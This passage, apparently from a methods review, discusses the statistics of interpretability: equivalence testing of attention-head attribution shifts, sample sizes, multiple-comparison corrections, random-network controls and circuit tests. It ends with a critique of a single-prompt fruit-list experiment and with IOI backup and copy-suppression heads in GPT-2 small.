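The researcher cannot call the head either changed or stable with ten pairs, but can call it both with 100, because the shift is probably real but too small to matter.

Head F passes TOST even though every individual shift is at least 1 logit in size, because its average shift over 100 pairs is 0, with a 90% interval of about ±0.17. The researcher therefore needs an additional condition on individual prompts, such as requiring at least 90% of the shifts to lie within a somewhat wider margin. Reporting the average absolute shift, which is 1.0 for head F, would also show the problem.

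The result depends heavily on the margin. *Claims, Designs, and Guarantees* recommends choosing and justifying it on practical grounds before seeing the data. In medicine, patients can help set it. *Making 'null effects' informative* gives the example of back pain, where 9 mm on a 100 mm scale is about the smallest change that patients feel as an improvement. Logits have no such reference point, but they translate into odds. An increase of 0.2 in the logit difference multiplies the odds of one name over the other by about 1.22. Another option is to make an edit that should not matter, such as replacing "store" with "shop", and base the margin on the shifts it causes in a separate set of prompts.

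Reporting several margins shows readers how much the conclusion depends on the choice of margin. *Response drift across frontier large language models* (2026) uses a main margin of 5 percentage points to compare eight models, and repeats the tests at 3 and 7. Looking for the smallest margin that the data would pass is less convincing. For head A with 100 pairs, that margin would be about 0.18. *LLM-as-a-Judge Version Shift* (2026) calls such figures exclusion bounds, because they rule out larger effects but do not establish equivalence. It treats one of its bounds, ±0.427, as inconclusive.

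According to *Equivalence testing and run-count design for stochastic machine-learning experiments*, using the two tests together requires no correction, but running them on 144 heads still creates a multiple-comparisons problem.

### Published cut-offs and typo-sensitive heads

Papers do not seem to share a threshold for calling a head changed. Even "two standard deviations" has different meanings. Zhang and Nanda used the spread of effects across heads, while Rai and Ganguly used the variation in one head's effect over five training runs of the same architecture, by which 12 of the 16 heads they tested were significant. Chughtai and colleagues used a ratio of ten to sort heads by what they read, and Xu and colleagues used a permutation test with p below 0.05. These cut-offs apply to different quantities, so one cannot be converted into another.

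Another approach is to choose a fixed percentage of heads. Tsuji, Hiraoka and colleagues (2025) did this in *Investigating Neurons and Heads in Transformer-based LLMs for Typographical Errors* to find heads that respond to typos. They asked ten models from the Gemma 2, Llama 3 and Qwen 2.5 families to name a word from its definition, such as "cygnet" for "a young swan". They selected definitions that the model answered correctly, then inserted a random letter or digit into an important word.

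Because a typo can also change the number of tokens ("youneg" becomes "you" and "neg"), Tsuji and colleagues made a third version of each prompt, with the correct spelling split into as many tokens as the typo version ("y" and "oung"). They measured how concentrated each head's attention was by its distance from perfectly even attention, adjusted for prompt length, and calculated:

$$\Delta_h = s_{\text{typo}} - \max(s_{\text{clean}},\ s_{\text{split}})$$

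In one study of typos, the typo heads were the 1.5% of heads with the largest absolute scores, which gave 3 heads in the smallest Gemma model and 22 in the largest. This rule always selects the same number of heads in a given model, even if the typos changed nothing.

The most extreme scores were negative, meaning that attention was more spread out on typo prompts. Tsuji and colleagues concluded that these heads handle typos by taking in more of the context. But the formula does not properly remove the effect of splitting words when the score is negative. In an invented example, a head's concentration is 0.60 on the clean prompt and 0.50 on both the split and typo prompts. Splitting alone explains the change, yet the head scores −0.10 because the formula subtracts the larger clean value instead of the split value. Some of the typo heads may therefore be responding to tokenisation. In emilyzfliu's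 comparison, by contrast, character edits mostly made GPT-2 small's attention more concentrated.

Tsuji and colleagues identified the heads on 100 prompts and then disabled them on the remaining 4,900. They also disabled an equal number of randomly chosen heads for comparison.

| Model | Heads disabled | Accuracy, clean | Accuracy, one typo |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B | none | 1.00 | 0.86 |
| | random | 0.87 | 0.80 |
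| | typo heads | 0.81 | 0.75 |
| Gemma 2 9B | none | 1.00 | 0.93 |
| | random | 0.80 | 0.76 |
| | typo heads | 0.89 | 0.81 |
| Gemma 2 27B | none | 1.00 | 0.95 |
| | random | 0.35 | 0.33 |
| | typo heads | 0.69 | 0.67 |

Disabling the typo heads hurt performance on clean prompts about as much as on prompts with typos, or more, so these heads do not seem to specialise in typos. In the two larger models, disabling random heads did more damage than disabling the typo heads. However, each experiment ran only once, and a single random selection could have included a few heads that the model depends on.

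They also acknowledge that their method cannot distinguish heads that correct typos from heads that typos disrupt. Comparing the typo prompts that a model still answers correctly with those it gets wrong, as they did for individual neurons, would help separate the two. For late heads, DLA would also help, because a disrupted head should contribute less to the right answer's logit than it does on the clean prompt.

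### Families of prompts

An average over prompts can also combine groups that the model handles differently, such as the two groups of IOI prompts in *Finding Interpretable Prompt-Specific Circuits in Language Models*. To find these groups, Franco and colleagues recorded which earlier components supplied the signals that made each head attend where it did. They then measured the distance between two prompts' circuits by how many labelled connections they shared:

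$$d(A, B) = 1 - \frac{|A \cap B|}{|A \cup B|}$$

If two circuits contain 100 distinct connections in total and share 60 of them, the distance between the circuits is 0.4. In GPT-2 small, the grouping followed the order of the names, and the 15 sentence templates had little effect on it. In Pythia-160M, the groups were smaller and followed the wording of the templates. A researcher therefore can't assume that the groups found in one model apply to another.

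A common corruption changes the second "John" to "Mary", which moves a GPT-2 small prompt from one name order to the other. Head 9.9 may support the right answer equally well on both prompts, but Franco and colleagues found that the signals reaching it at the same position in the two orders pointed in partly opposite directions (a negative cosine similarity). The head's DLA could therefore stay stable despite a substantial change upstream.

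They also described what the signals seemed to represent. When the right answer came second, four heads marked its position with a signal they summarised as "second item in a parallel pair". When the right answer came first, head 9.9 relied on more general cues about repeated or parallel structure. These descriptions are suggestive at best, because a language model wrote and judged them, and only 63% of the signals in GPT-2 small passed the statistical check for a reliable description.

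Name order could produce a head like F. Suppose a head contributes 1.3 logits when the right answer comes first and 0.3 when it comes second. Swapping the roles lowers its contribution by 1 on the first family of prompts and raises it by 1 on the second. If the clean set contains equal numbers of both, an answer-following comparison gives an average of 0.8 on both the clean and corrupted inputs. If the clean set contains only one family, the comparison gives a shift of −1 or +1. Classifying the head separately for each family shows that it is sensitive to name order.

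Families can also have several levels. In mGPT, a multilingual model, Franco and colleagues found that circuits for English, Spanish, French and Portuguese prompts grouped first by name order and then by language. The model reused many components across languages, but the signals passing between them were often language-specific.

### Stability across retrained models

All of these criteria compare heads in one trained model across different inputs. They don't test whether training the same architecture again from different random starting weights would produce similar heads. Bali, Stanley and colleagues (2026) studied this in *Quantifying LLM Attention-Head Stability* by training 26 configurations of small GPT-style models. They trained each 2-, 4- and 8-layer configuration 50 times, and each 12-layer configuration, the size of GPT-2 small, five times.

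Head numbers are arbitrary, so a head in one training run may correspond to a head with a different number in another. Bali and colleagues matched heads by their attention patterns. For each head $h$ in one model, they found the most similar head in the same layer of each retrained model and averaged the similarities:

$$S_h = \frac{1}{N-1} \sum_{n} \max_{h'} \ \overline{\cos}\big(A_h,\ A^{(n)}_{h'}\big)$$

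Here $N$ is the number of trained models, $A$ is an attention pattern, the sum runs over the other models, and the bar denotes an average over prompts.

Heads in the middle layers were the least stable. In an 8-layer model with 8 heads per layer, average stability was about 1.0 in layer 1 and 0.70 in layer 5. The drop was larger in deeper models, and stability decreased as prompts grew from 5 to 50 tokens. In later layers, disabling the less stable heads tended to harm the model more than disabling the stable ones, although the correlations were small and noisy.

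Replacing the Adam optimiser with AdamW, which applies weight decay differently, also clearly improved stability in the 8- and 12-layer models, and their predictions stayed about as good. The gains were small in 2- and 4-layer models with MLPs.

Some of the dip in the middle layers may come from how heads are matched. Bali and colleagues also found that middle-layer heads differed most from other heads in their layer. In a layer where many heads have similar patterns, any head is likely to have a close match in another model, even if the two do different things. The measure also ignores what a head writes, so two heads that attend to the same tokens could have very different DLA.

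The residual stream was more similar across trainings than the attention heads were, but the comparison is inexact because the researchers used a different similarity measure for the stream. It is still plausible that models can build similar representations with different heads. If so, a finding that head 9.9 in GPT-2 small is stable under a corruption may not apply to any particular head in a retrained copy.

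Rai and Ganguly report much stronger agreement in their particle model. The same numbered heads were the most important across five random seeds, and their effects varied only slightly. This is surprising because nothing in the architecture should give head 1 of a layer a different role from head 2 before training. Perhaps the five models were not fully independent, for example because they started from the same weights.

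## Judging whether a small shift is meaningful

Suppose a head's DLA falls by 0.05 logits on average between the clean and corrupted prompts. The fall could be an accident of the prompts the researcher used. It could be real but unrelated to the information that the corruption removed, if the head reacts to any edit. Or it could be a response to losing that information, but too small to affect the answer. Adding prompts reduces the risk of an accident, and trying irrelevant edits shows whether the response is specific. Comparing the shift with the change in the model's logit difference shows how much it matters.

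### Sampling error and the number of pairs

If the shifts have a standard deviation of 0.3 logits across pairs (an invented value, like the others in this part), 100 pairs give a standard error of 0.03. The 95% interval around a shift of −0.05 then runs from −0.11 to +0.01, so the true shift could be zero.

Pairing is what keeps the standard deviation this small. A head's DLA may vary a great deal between sentences, but a sentence with a high value on the clean prompt usually has a high value on the corrupted copy too, and subtracting removes what the two have in common:

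$$s_{\Delta}^2 = s_c^2 + s_k^2 - 2\rho\, s_c s_k$$

Here $s_c$ and $s_k$ are the standard deviations of the clean and corrupted values, and $\rho$ is the correlation between them. If both standard deviations are 0.8 and the correlation is 0.93, the shifts have a standard deviation of only 0.3.

To plan a study, the researcher chooses the smallest shift worth detecting, $\Delta$, and calculates how many pairs it takes to detect a shift of that size reliably:

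$$n = \left(\frac{(z_{\alpha/2} + z_{\text{power}})\, s_\Delta}{\Delta}\right)^2$$

For a two-sided test at the 5% level, $z_{\alpha/2}$ is 1.96. For 80% power, meaning an 80% chance of detecting the shift if it exists, $z_{\text{power}}$ is 0.84. With a standard deviation of 0.3 and a shift of 0.05, the formula gives 283 pairs. Detecting half the shift would take four times as many. Comparing two unpaired sets of prompts would take about 4,000 of each kind.

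A study that is too small also exaggerates the effects it finds. With 100 pairs, the chance of detecting a true shift of 0.05 is only about 38%. The observed shift must reach 0.059 to be significant, so every significant result in the right direction overstates the true shift.

The formula assumes that the pairs are independent, but prompts from the same template may have similar shifts. If 283 pairs come from 15 templates and the correlation between shifts from the same template is 0.1, the pairs carry about as much information as 101 independent pairs. In that case, writing more templates helps more than putting new names into the old ones.

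The bootstrap estimates sampling error by simulation. From 283 pairs, the researcher draws 283 at random with replacement and averages their shifts. After a few thousand repetitions, the middle 95% of the averages forms a 95% interval. Each draw has to keep a clean prompt and its corrupted copy together, or the benefit of pairing is lost. Drawing whole templates instead of single pairs accounts for the similarity between pairs from the same template. The researcher doesn't have to run the model again, and the same procedure works for medians, ratios and rank correlations.

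A narrow bootstrap interval is informative only if there is something sensible to compare it with. In their study of particle jets, Rai and Ganguly restored one head's clean output in a corrupted run and measured how far a later head's output moved. The largest average movement was 1.454, with a 95% interval of 1.417 to 1.494 from 500 resamples of 2,000 jets. Because this measure is a length and can't be negative, almost any disturbance would give a value above zero. A more useful comparison than zero would be how far the later head's output moves when the researcher disturbs an unrelated head by the same amount.

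### Testing many heads at once

If none of GPT-2 small's 144 heads responds to a corruption and the researcher tests each at the 5% level, about seven will look significant by chance. If the tests were independent, the chance of at least one false positive would be over 99.9%.

The Bonferroni correction divides the significance level by the number of tests, here 0.05/144, or about 0.00035. This limits the chance of any false alarm to 5%, but it makes small shifts harder to detect, so the earlier example would need about 700 pairs instead of 283. The less strict Benjamini–Hochberg procedure sorts the p-values, compares the $k$-th smallest with $0.05k/144$, and reports every head up to the last one that passes. On average, no more than 5% of the reported heads should be false alarms. The usual guarantee requires the tests to be independent or positively related, which may not hold here because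 heads that compensate for one another can shift in opposite directions.

A permutation test avoids assumptions about how the heads are related. In each round, the researcher swaps the clean and corrupted labels in randomly chosen pairs, using the same swaps for all 144 heads. They then divide each head's average shift by its standard error and record the largest absolute value. A head counts as changed if its absolute value under the original labels exceeds 95% of these maxima. This threshold accounts for the number of heads tested.

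A shift that stands out among 144 heads is probably partly due to chance, so it will tend to be smaller on new prompts. Neuroscientists had the same problem when they used the same data to select brain regions and estimate the effects in them. Choosing heads on one set of prompts and measuring their shifts on another avoids this problem.

### Rounding error

Many models run in bfloat16, a 16-bit format that keeps only about two or three significant digits. The gap between neighbouring values grows with their size, from 0.0625 for values between 8 and 16 to 0.25 for values between 32 and 64. If the logits of "Mary" and "John" are both between 8 and 16, the reported logit difference can only change in steps of 0.0625, so it can't show a change of 0.05 on a single prompt.

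Averaging over pairs reduces the effect of rounding errors. If these errors behave like random noise, rounding four logits (two answers in two runs) adds a standard deviation of about 0.036 to a shift in the logit difference. That is negligible beside a spread of 0.3 across pairs, but it could account for most of a 0.05 shift on one pair. Running the same prompt again may reproduce the same rounding, so agreement between repeated runs doesn't rule out rounding error.

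Calculating DLA in 32-bit precision avoids the 0.0625 steps, but the head's output still contains rounding errors from the run. The mismatch of about 0.045 nats in Gao and Gao's 16-bit runs may not come from any single head, but it is large enough to justify rerunning some pairs in 32-bit precision before interpreting shifts of 0.05.

### Edits that should not matter

A real shift in a head's contribution may not be specific to the information under study. The contribution might fall when the second "John" becomes "Alice", but also when "gave" becomes "handed". To check for this, the researcher can apply a range of irrelevant edits and paraphrases to the same clean prompts and calculate the head's average shift for each. These averages form a null distribution, which shows how much the head's contribution changes when the information under study stays the same. The edits should be as large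 as the real corruption and in similar positions, since changing a name may disturb a model more than changing a verb.

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) gives a formula for turning such comparisons into a p-value:

$$\hat{p} = \frac{1 + \#\{T_{\text{null}} \ge T_{\text{obs}}\}}{B+1}$$

$T_{\text{obs}}$ is the observed statistic, here the size of the head's shift, $B$ is the number of null values, and the count is the number of null values at least as large as $T_{\text{obs}}$. If six of 20 irrelevant edits shift a head by 0.05 or more, the p-value for a shift of −0.05 is 7/21, or 0.33. The shift could be highly significant in a test against zero and still be typical of how the head responds to editing. Using the formula means treating the real corruption as if it came from the same pool as the irrelevant edits, so a badly chosen pool gives a misleading p-value.

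With 20 null values, the smallest possible p-value is 1/21, or 0.048. That is just below the 0.05 threshold for one head chosen in advance, but a Bonferroni correction over 144 heads would require at least 2,879 null values. Twenty are enough if each null value is the largest shift among all the heads for one irrelevant edit, because the maximum accounts for searching across heads. Each head's shift should first be divided by its usual spread, or the few heads whose shifts vary most will set the maximum every time.

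Another possible control is to shuffle the pairs, matching each clean prompt with the corrupted copy of a different sentence. This can change the spread of the differences, but it can't test the average shift, which stays the same because the same values enter the sum (provided each run keeps its own answer tokens). If a head's clean and corrupted values are much closer in true pairs than in shuffled ones, the head depends on features of the sentence that survive the corruption. If shuffling makes no difference, pairing hasn't made the estimate more precise, and the planned sample may be too small.

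### Controls with random networks

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* takes its name from a 2009 experiment in which neuroscientists put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people in social situations. A standard analysis at the time found brain regions that seemed to respond, because it did not correct for the number of places tested. The equivalent test in interpretability runs the whole analysis on a network with random weights. If the method still finds a mechanism, its result on the trained network needs a better explanation.

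*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* tests probes that predict whether a film review is positive from BERT's average activations in each layer, using 1,000 sentences. Probes on every layer of the trained model did much better than guessing. But none was statistically distinguishable from probes on 100 copies of the model with random weights, although those on the later layers came closest to a detectable difference. The words themselves carry much information about sentiment, and random layers preserve enough of it for a probe to use.

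In a second experiment, probes identified parts of speech, such as nouns and verbs. Only the probes on BERT's middle layers were significantly more accurate than those on the random copies. The other layers may still contain this information, but the probes' accuracy on them is not evidence that training put it there.

Keeping the trained embeddings and randomising only the later layers gives a stricter control. In Pythia-160M, a small language model, probes predicted the coordinates of places from their names. Probes on the embeddings alone explained about 45% of the variation. This fell to about 38% after the randomised layers and rose slightly after the trained ones. Training the later layers therefore helps, but much less than a comparison with guessing would suggest.

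For DLA, randomising the whole network is a weak test, since a random network should have no consistent preference for the right name. A more relevant test is to rotate the change in a head's output to a random direction, keeping its length the same. In GPT-2 small's 768 dimensions, the cosine similarity between a random direction and the answer direction has a standard deviation of 0.036. If the actual similarity is 0.02, a random direction would match or exceed it in size more than half the time, so the head's output may be changing a lot without the change being specific to the answer direction. This test is still somewhat lenient, because real activations concentrate in a limited set of directions.

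### Comparing circuits with random circuits

Shi, Beltran-Velez and colleagues (2024), in *Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs*, developed similar controls for whole circuits. When testing a circuit, they replaced the inputs from the edges outside it with values from a corrupted prompt. Three of their tests compare a circuit with an ideal:

- **Equivalence:** on a random prompt, the circuit and the full model should be about equally likely to score higher. Shi and colleagues allowed the probability to differ from one half by up to 0.1.
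- **Independence:** after removing the circuit, the performance of what remains should be statistically unrelated to that of the full model.
- **Minimality:** removing any edge should matter more than removing an irrelevant one. To get irrelevant edges for comparison, they added random paths to the circuit and removed one of the new edges at a time.

| Circuit | Equivalence | Independence | Minimality |
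|---|---|---|---|
| Two circuits built into models by design | pass | pass | pass |
| Induction (continuing a repeated sequence) | fail | pass | pass |
| Python documentation | fail | fail | pass |
| IOI | fail | fail | fail |
| Greater-than (the war-years task) | fail | fail | fail |

A pass means only that the test found no significant fault, which is more likely with less data. It is therefore weaker evidence than a pass on the equivalence test described earlier, which requires ruling out a difference that matters. Shi and colleagues acknowledge that they did not study how often their equivalence and independence tests miss a fault. Their equivalence test also ignores the size of the differences, so a circuit could pass by doing slightly better than the full model on half of the prompts and much worse on the other half. In the minimality test, the Bonferroni correction favours the circuit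 by making it harder to declare any edge unnecessary.

A circuit that fails these tests can still be useful. Shi and colleagues also compared each circuit with 100 random ones and required it to reproduce the model better than at least 90% of them, with 95% confidence, which in practice means beating at least 96 of the 100. The IOI circuit passed even when the random circuits contained 90% of the model's edges, presumably because most of them lacked something essential. However, removing about 20% of the IOI circuit's edges hardly affected how well it reproduced the model, so it also had unnecessary parts.

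Tests that remove a circuit were harder to interpret. Removing the IOI circuit did more damage than removing random circuits of the same size. But replacing every edge in the model with its value from the corrupted prompt did less damage than replacing only the circuit's edges. This unexpected result disappeared when the researchers used zeros instead of corrupted values, so they concluded that damage from removal is not enough to judge a circuit.

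Rai and Ganguly used random sets of heads in a similar way. They measured performance by AUC, the probability that a randomly chosen top-quark jet scores higher than a randomly chosen background jet. With only their six chosen heads active, the model's AUC was 0.953. Random sets of six averaged 0.869, but 8 of the 200 sets did at least as well as the chosen one. The formula above gives a p-value of 9/201, or 0.045. The chosen circuit's performance is unusual but far from unique, since at the sampled rate of 8 in 200, about 320 of the 8,008 possible sets of six would do at least as well.

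More data can't always show which circuit is right. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* gives the example of a model with two internal parts that both copy the input, and an output that is on if either part is on. Keeping only one part reproduces the model's output perfectly, whichever part it is. Ordinary prompts will never show that the model uses both parts, but switching on one part while the input is off can show this.

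A single head's attribution shift can be compared with the distribution of shifts among heads that have no known role in the task, just as a circuit can be compared with random circuits. In GPT-2 small, 118 heads are outside the IOI circuit. If a head's shift is smaller than many of theirs, the shift is weak evidence that the head responds to the repeated name in particular. Some of the 118 heads may have undiscovered roles, which would make the comparison too strict.

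### Comparing a shift with the model's total change

If removing the repetition reduces GPT-2 small's average logit difference from 3.56 to zero, a head that shifts by −0.05 accounts for 1.4% of the fall. If the corruption swaps the names' roles and reverses the logit difference, the same shift accounts for 0.7% of the change. A shift of 0.05 changes the odds of one name over the other by about 5%.

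When large shifts cancel and leave only a small total change, it makes more sense to divide a head's shift by the sum of the absolute shifts, which gives the head's share of all the shifts across the model.

Many small shifts can add up to a large one. Forty heads that each shift by −0.05 would together lower the logit difference by 2 logits, more than half of the fall in this example. Their total shift is also easier to detect than any single head's. If the heads' shifts vary independently across pairs, each with a standard deviation of 0.3, then over 283 pairs each head's mean shift is 2.8 standard errors from zero, while the group's is nearly 18. In a real model the heads will not be independent, so the researcher should add up the shifts within each pair before calculating the standard error. The group also has to be chosen in advance or on separate prompts, because selecting the 40 heads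 with the largest falls guarantees a large total.

### How much edge scores vary

In *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation*, presented at ICML, Méloux, Portet and Peyrard (2026) measured how much circuit results depend on the prompts and settings. They tested GPT-2 small and two versions of Llama 3.2 with about a billion parameters on IOI, greater-than, and subject–verb agreement (choosing the verb form that matches a singular or plural noun).

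An edge's exact score in GPT-2 small is the change in the model's output when the signal along that edge is replaced with its value from the corrupted prompt. Across prompts, the standard deviation of an edge's exact score was often close to half its mean. With edge attribution patching, a faster method that estimates each score from a gradient, the standard deviation often exceeded the mean.

Méloux and colleagues describe the causal effect of an edge as highly variable, but an effect that varies between prompts can still have a precisely estimated average. If the standard deviation is half the mean, 100 independent prompts give a standard error of 5% of the mean. With the faster method, a standard deviation equal to the mean would give a standard error of 10%. Averages this precise are enough to establish that a strong edge has an effect, but they are less reliable for deciding between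 edges whose scores are close to the cut-off for inclusion in a circuit.

To see how this affected whole circuits, they resampled each dataset 100 times and extracted a circuit from each sample with a refined version of the gradient method. For each pair of circuits, they computed the Jaccard index, the fraction of the pair's combined edges that both circuits contain. The index averaged 0.561 over all models and tasks, but individual results varied widely.

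| Model | IOI | Greater-than | Subject–verb agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small | 0.67 | – | 1.00 |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 0.39 | 0.42 | 0.66 |
| Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct | 0.34 | 0.33 | 0.69 |

The index is hard to interpret without the circuit sizes. GPT-2 small's perfect score for subject–verb agreement is unimpressive because the circuit typically contained a single edge. Its IOI circuits had about 20 edges, and two 20-edge circuits that share 16 edges score 0.67. For Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, the IOI circuits in a related comparison had only 3 to 12 edges, so one or two borderline edges could lower the index a lot. Those circuits also disagreed with the full model's prediction on at least 69% of prompts. Their instability shows that the method works poorly in that setting, but it is weaker evidence about circuits that reproduce the model well.

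Circuits were more consistent when Méloux and colleagues generated new datasets (0.790) or paraphrased the prompts (0.799), but the paraphrasing average excludes subject–verb agreement. Across the five combinations of model and task that all three experiments share, the averages are 0.43 for resampling, 0.75 for new datasets and 0.80 for paraphrases. The gap between resampling and new datasets is surprising because a new dataset should vary about as much as a resampled one of the same size. Perhaps the datasets differed in size or variety.

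Settings also mattered. For greater-than in Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, they compared circuits from seven settings with the most typical of the seven. The least similar circuit had an index of 0.086, yet its predictions disagreed with the model's 20% of the time, compared with 19% for the most typical circuit. In GPT-2 small, they varied several settings at once and collected 330 greater-than circuits. Only 464 of the model's 32,491 edges appeared in any of them. Head 9.9's direct connection to the logits, the path that DLA measures, appeared in 84% of the circuits, and head 7.6's appeared in 50%.

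Méloux and colleagues added Gaussian noise to GPT-2 small's token embeddings at nine amplitudes from 0.01 to 5, and the set of important edges changed with the amplitude. The overlap between circuits varied most, relative to its average, at an amplitude of around 0.2. They recommend testing a range of amplitudes, because a result from one may not hold at others.

They also suggest that researchers call a circuit stable only if its average Jaccard index is above 0.8 over at least 100 resamples, and stress that the figure is tentative. Two 20-edge circuits would need to share at least 18 edges to exceed it. Only the circuit for subject–verb agreement in GPT-2 small meets this criterion.

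These figures are for edge patching scores, which include the responses of later components. They don't show how much a head's DLA or attribution shift varies, but the same method can be applied to those shifts. A researcher can resample the pairs, reclassify every head each time, and report how often each one counts as changed. Pomerants, Nikankin and colleagues (2026), in *Induction Meets Biology*, applied a related check to protein sequence models, interpreting only the heads that their search selected consistently across repeated runs. This left 149 of 1,152 heads in one model and 102 of 648 in the other.

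### A bootstrap interval that is too narrow

Nikankin, Arad and colleagues (2025), in *BlackboxNLP-2025 MIB Shared Task*, used the bootstrap to filter edges before building a circuit, after noticing that some edges' scores changed sign between samples of the data. In GPT-2 small on IOI, 9.1% of edges had both positive and negative scores across ten samples.

Their filter draws ten datasets of the original size, calculates each edge's average score in each one, and forms the interval

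$$\mu_e \pm 1.96\,\frac{\sigma_e}{\sqrt{10}}$$

where $\mu_e$ and $\sigma_e$ are the mean and standard deviation of the ten averages. It keeps an edge only if the whole interval is beyond a fixed threshold.

Dividing the standard deviation of the ten bootstrap values by $\sqrt{10}$ is a mistake if the interval is meant to describe uncertainty about the edge's average score. Each of the ten values is an average over a full-size dataset, so their standard deviation already estimates the standard error. Dividing it by $\sqrt{10}$ instead shows how precisely ten resamples locate the centre of the bootstrap distribution. The resulting interval would shrink towards zero width as resamples were added, even if the number of prompts stayed the same.

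The published intervals are therefore about 3.2 times too narrow. If an edge has an average of 0.03 and a standard error of 0.02 (invented values), the correct 95% interval is about −0.01 to 0.07, which includes zero, but the filter's interval is about 0.02 to 0.04. With a threshold of zero, an edge with no average effect would pass more than half the time, instead of 5% of the time. A higher threshold would reduce these errors but would not correct the interval.

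The filter can still be useful for building circuits. On validation data, it improved a score for circuits' task performance in all six combinations of model and task, but worsened a score for closeness to the full model's behaviour in four of them. Nikankin and colleagues also tried 5 and 15 resamples and found no consistent advantage for either.

For a head's attribution shift, the researcher can use the bootstrap standard deviation without dividing it, or take percentiles as described earlier. Ten resamples are too few for reliable percentiles, but running thousands takes almost no compute once the researcher has the shift for each pair.

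### A fruit-list experiment with one pair of prompts

A blog post about Qwen1.5-1.8B-Chat, by a self-described beginner in interpretability, shows that a single pair of prompts can establish little about a small shift. The clean prompt lists a peach, an orange, a grape and a mango, then repeats all but the mango, so the next word should be "Mango". The corrupted prompt repeats the mango instead of the orange, which makes "Orange" the right answer. The logit of "Mango" minus that of "Orange" was 9.35 on the clean prompt and −10.72 on the corrupted one.

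The post gives the contribution of head 4 in layer 12 to the logit of each fruit:

| Fruit | Clean | Corrupted | Shift |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mango | +0.087 | +0.062 | −0.025 |
| Orange | −0.067 | +0.141 | +0.208 |
| Peach | +0.063 | +0.117 | +0.054 |
| Grape | −0.167 | +0.062 | +0.229 |

The head's direct logit attribution (DLA) for "Mango" minus "Orange" goes from 0.154 to −0.079, a shift of −0.233. The head supports the right answer on both prompts, which the post describes as a weak but accurate vote for the missing fruit. But the shift is only 1.2% of the model's total change of −20.07 logits. The true percentage could be higher or lower, because the post describes multiplying the head's output by the unembedding matrix but doesn't mention the final normalisation.

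The other fruits provide a control. Both prompts count off the peach and the grape in the same places, so a head that tracks only the missing fruit should score those two the same way in both. But this head's score for "Grape" minus "Peach" rises by 0.175, three quarters of the shift for the two answers. Some of the apparent tracking may therefore be a general response to the edit.

One pair can't show how much the shift varies across pairs, so the shift has no standard error. It also can't show whether the head is responding to the missing fruit, to the words "Mango" and "Orange", or to their places in the list. The head was also found by searching a model with 384 heads. If the standard deviation across pairs were 0.3, detecting a shift of this size would take about 15 pairs for a head chosen in advance, and about 45 after a Bonferroni correction for all 384.

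A head with a small DLA shift can still be important. Restoring the clean outputs of heads 4 and 9 in layer 12 moved the corrupted run 74.8% of the way back to the clean logit difference, or about 15 logits. Restoring either head alone recovered 17.2%. The two heads must therefore act mainly through their effects on later layers, which DLA doesn't measure. This result also comes from one pair, but 15 logits is far too large to be a rounding error.

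The post's main conclusion rests on an experiment that set the output of all 16 heads in layer 12 to zero. The model kept 92.6% of its logit difference on the clean prompt, but on the corrupted prompt the logit difference went from −10.72 to +0.08. The post interprets this change as a collapse and concludes that layer 12 was the only remaining path carrying the correct signal and that every other path promoted the corrupted answer.

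The signs don't support that interpretation. A negative difference means the model prefers "Orange", the right answer to the corrupted prompt. Removing the layer's attention eliminated that preference, so the layer must have supported "Orange", either directly or through later layers. If it had been the only path supporting "Mango", removing it would have made the difference more negative. If the "correct signal" means "Orange" instead, the other paths can't all have promoted it too, because the preference vanished without this layer.

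The post also reports that restoring the first layer's MLP output recovered about 99.5% of the clean logit difference, and suggests that this happened because the output hardly differs between the prompts. But replacing an output with a nearly identical one would recover about 0%. More likely, the output still identifies each word, so restoring it at every position effectively turns the corrupted prompt back into the clean one. In that case, an intervention outside layer 12 can also rescue the corrupted run.

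The order of the fruits may explain why the clean prompt depends so little on layer 12. The list contains "Grape and Mango", and both prompts end with "Grape and 1". A model could answer the clean prompt correctly by continuing the list in order, without working out which fruit is missing, but the same shortcut gives "Mango" on the corrupted prompt, which is wrong. Running the experiment on many lists, with the missing fruit in a different place each time, would test this explanation.

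## How later heads and layers respond and compensate

A late attention head reads a residual stream that earlier heads have written to, so its contribution may shift only because theirs did. When the later shift offsets the earlier one, researchers call this self-repair. Most of the evidence for self-repair comes from experiments that disable part of a model while leaving the prompt unchanged, rather than from comparisons of clean and corrupted prompts.

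### Backup heads and negative heads in the IOI circuit

Wang and colleagues were surprised that knocking out all three name movers reduced the logit difference by only 5%, or about 0.2 logits. Heads that had slightly favoured "Mary" before the knockout became the main contributors. The two negative name movers lowered the logit difference less than before, and one of them, head 10.7, began to raise it.

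Wang and colleagues classed eight heads as backup name movers because they had an effect above 2% after the knockout and belonged to no other class. They call this choice arbitrary, and the eight heads did not all behave alike before the knockout. Four (9.0, 10.1, 10.6 and 10.10) already behaved much like name movers. Heads 10.2 and 11.9 attended equally to both names and copied both, 11.2 favoured the first "John", and 9.7 attended to the second "John".

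Heads 9.0 and 9.7 can't be responding to the knockout, because they run in parallel with name movers 9.6 and 9.9, and before 10.0. They write the same vectors whether or not the name movers are knocked out, so if their measured effect on the answer grew, the cause must be the MLPs that process their output or the final normalisation. The four backup heads in layer 10 can respond to the loss of 9.6 and 9.9 but not of 10.0. Only 11.2 and 11.9 can respond to the loss of all three.

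### Copy suppression

McDougall, Conmy and colleagues (2023) explain in *Copy Suppression* why the negative heads weaken. Head 10.7 in GPT-2 small lowers the logit of a word that earlier components predict if that word already appears in the text. For example, after "All's fair in love and", earlier components predict a second "love". Head 10.7 attends back to the first "love" and lowers that word's logit, which makes "war" more likely.

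The head does this on ordinary web text as well as in the IOI task. When McDougall and colleagues kept only copy suppression in the head's output, 76.9% of its direct effect on the model's predictions remained. In the IOI task, the name movers supply the prediction that the negative heads suppress. Without the name movers, the negative heads attend less to "Mary" and so lower its logit less. Copy suppression could also explain why 10.7 changed sign. If the head now attends more to "John" than to "Mary", it mostly lowers the "John" logit, which raises the logit difference.

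To find out how much of the compensation came from each later head, McDougall and colleagues compared its contribution to the logit difference with the name movers in place, $x_c$, and without them, $y_c$:

$$\text{share}_c = \frac{y_c - x_c}{\sum_i (y_i - x_i)}$$

The two negative heads together accounted for 39% of the net total. Any later head whose contribution fell lowers that total, which makes the other heads' shares larger.

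Backup heads compensate when the name movers are removed. Normally, the name movers' output makes the backup heads attend less to "Mary", the name being copied. Without that output, the backup heads attend to "Mary" more and copy it into the output themselves.

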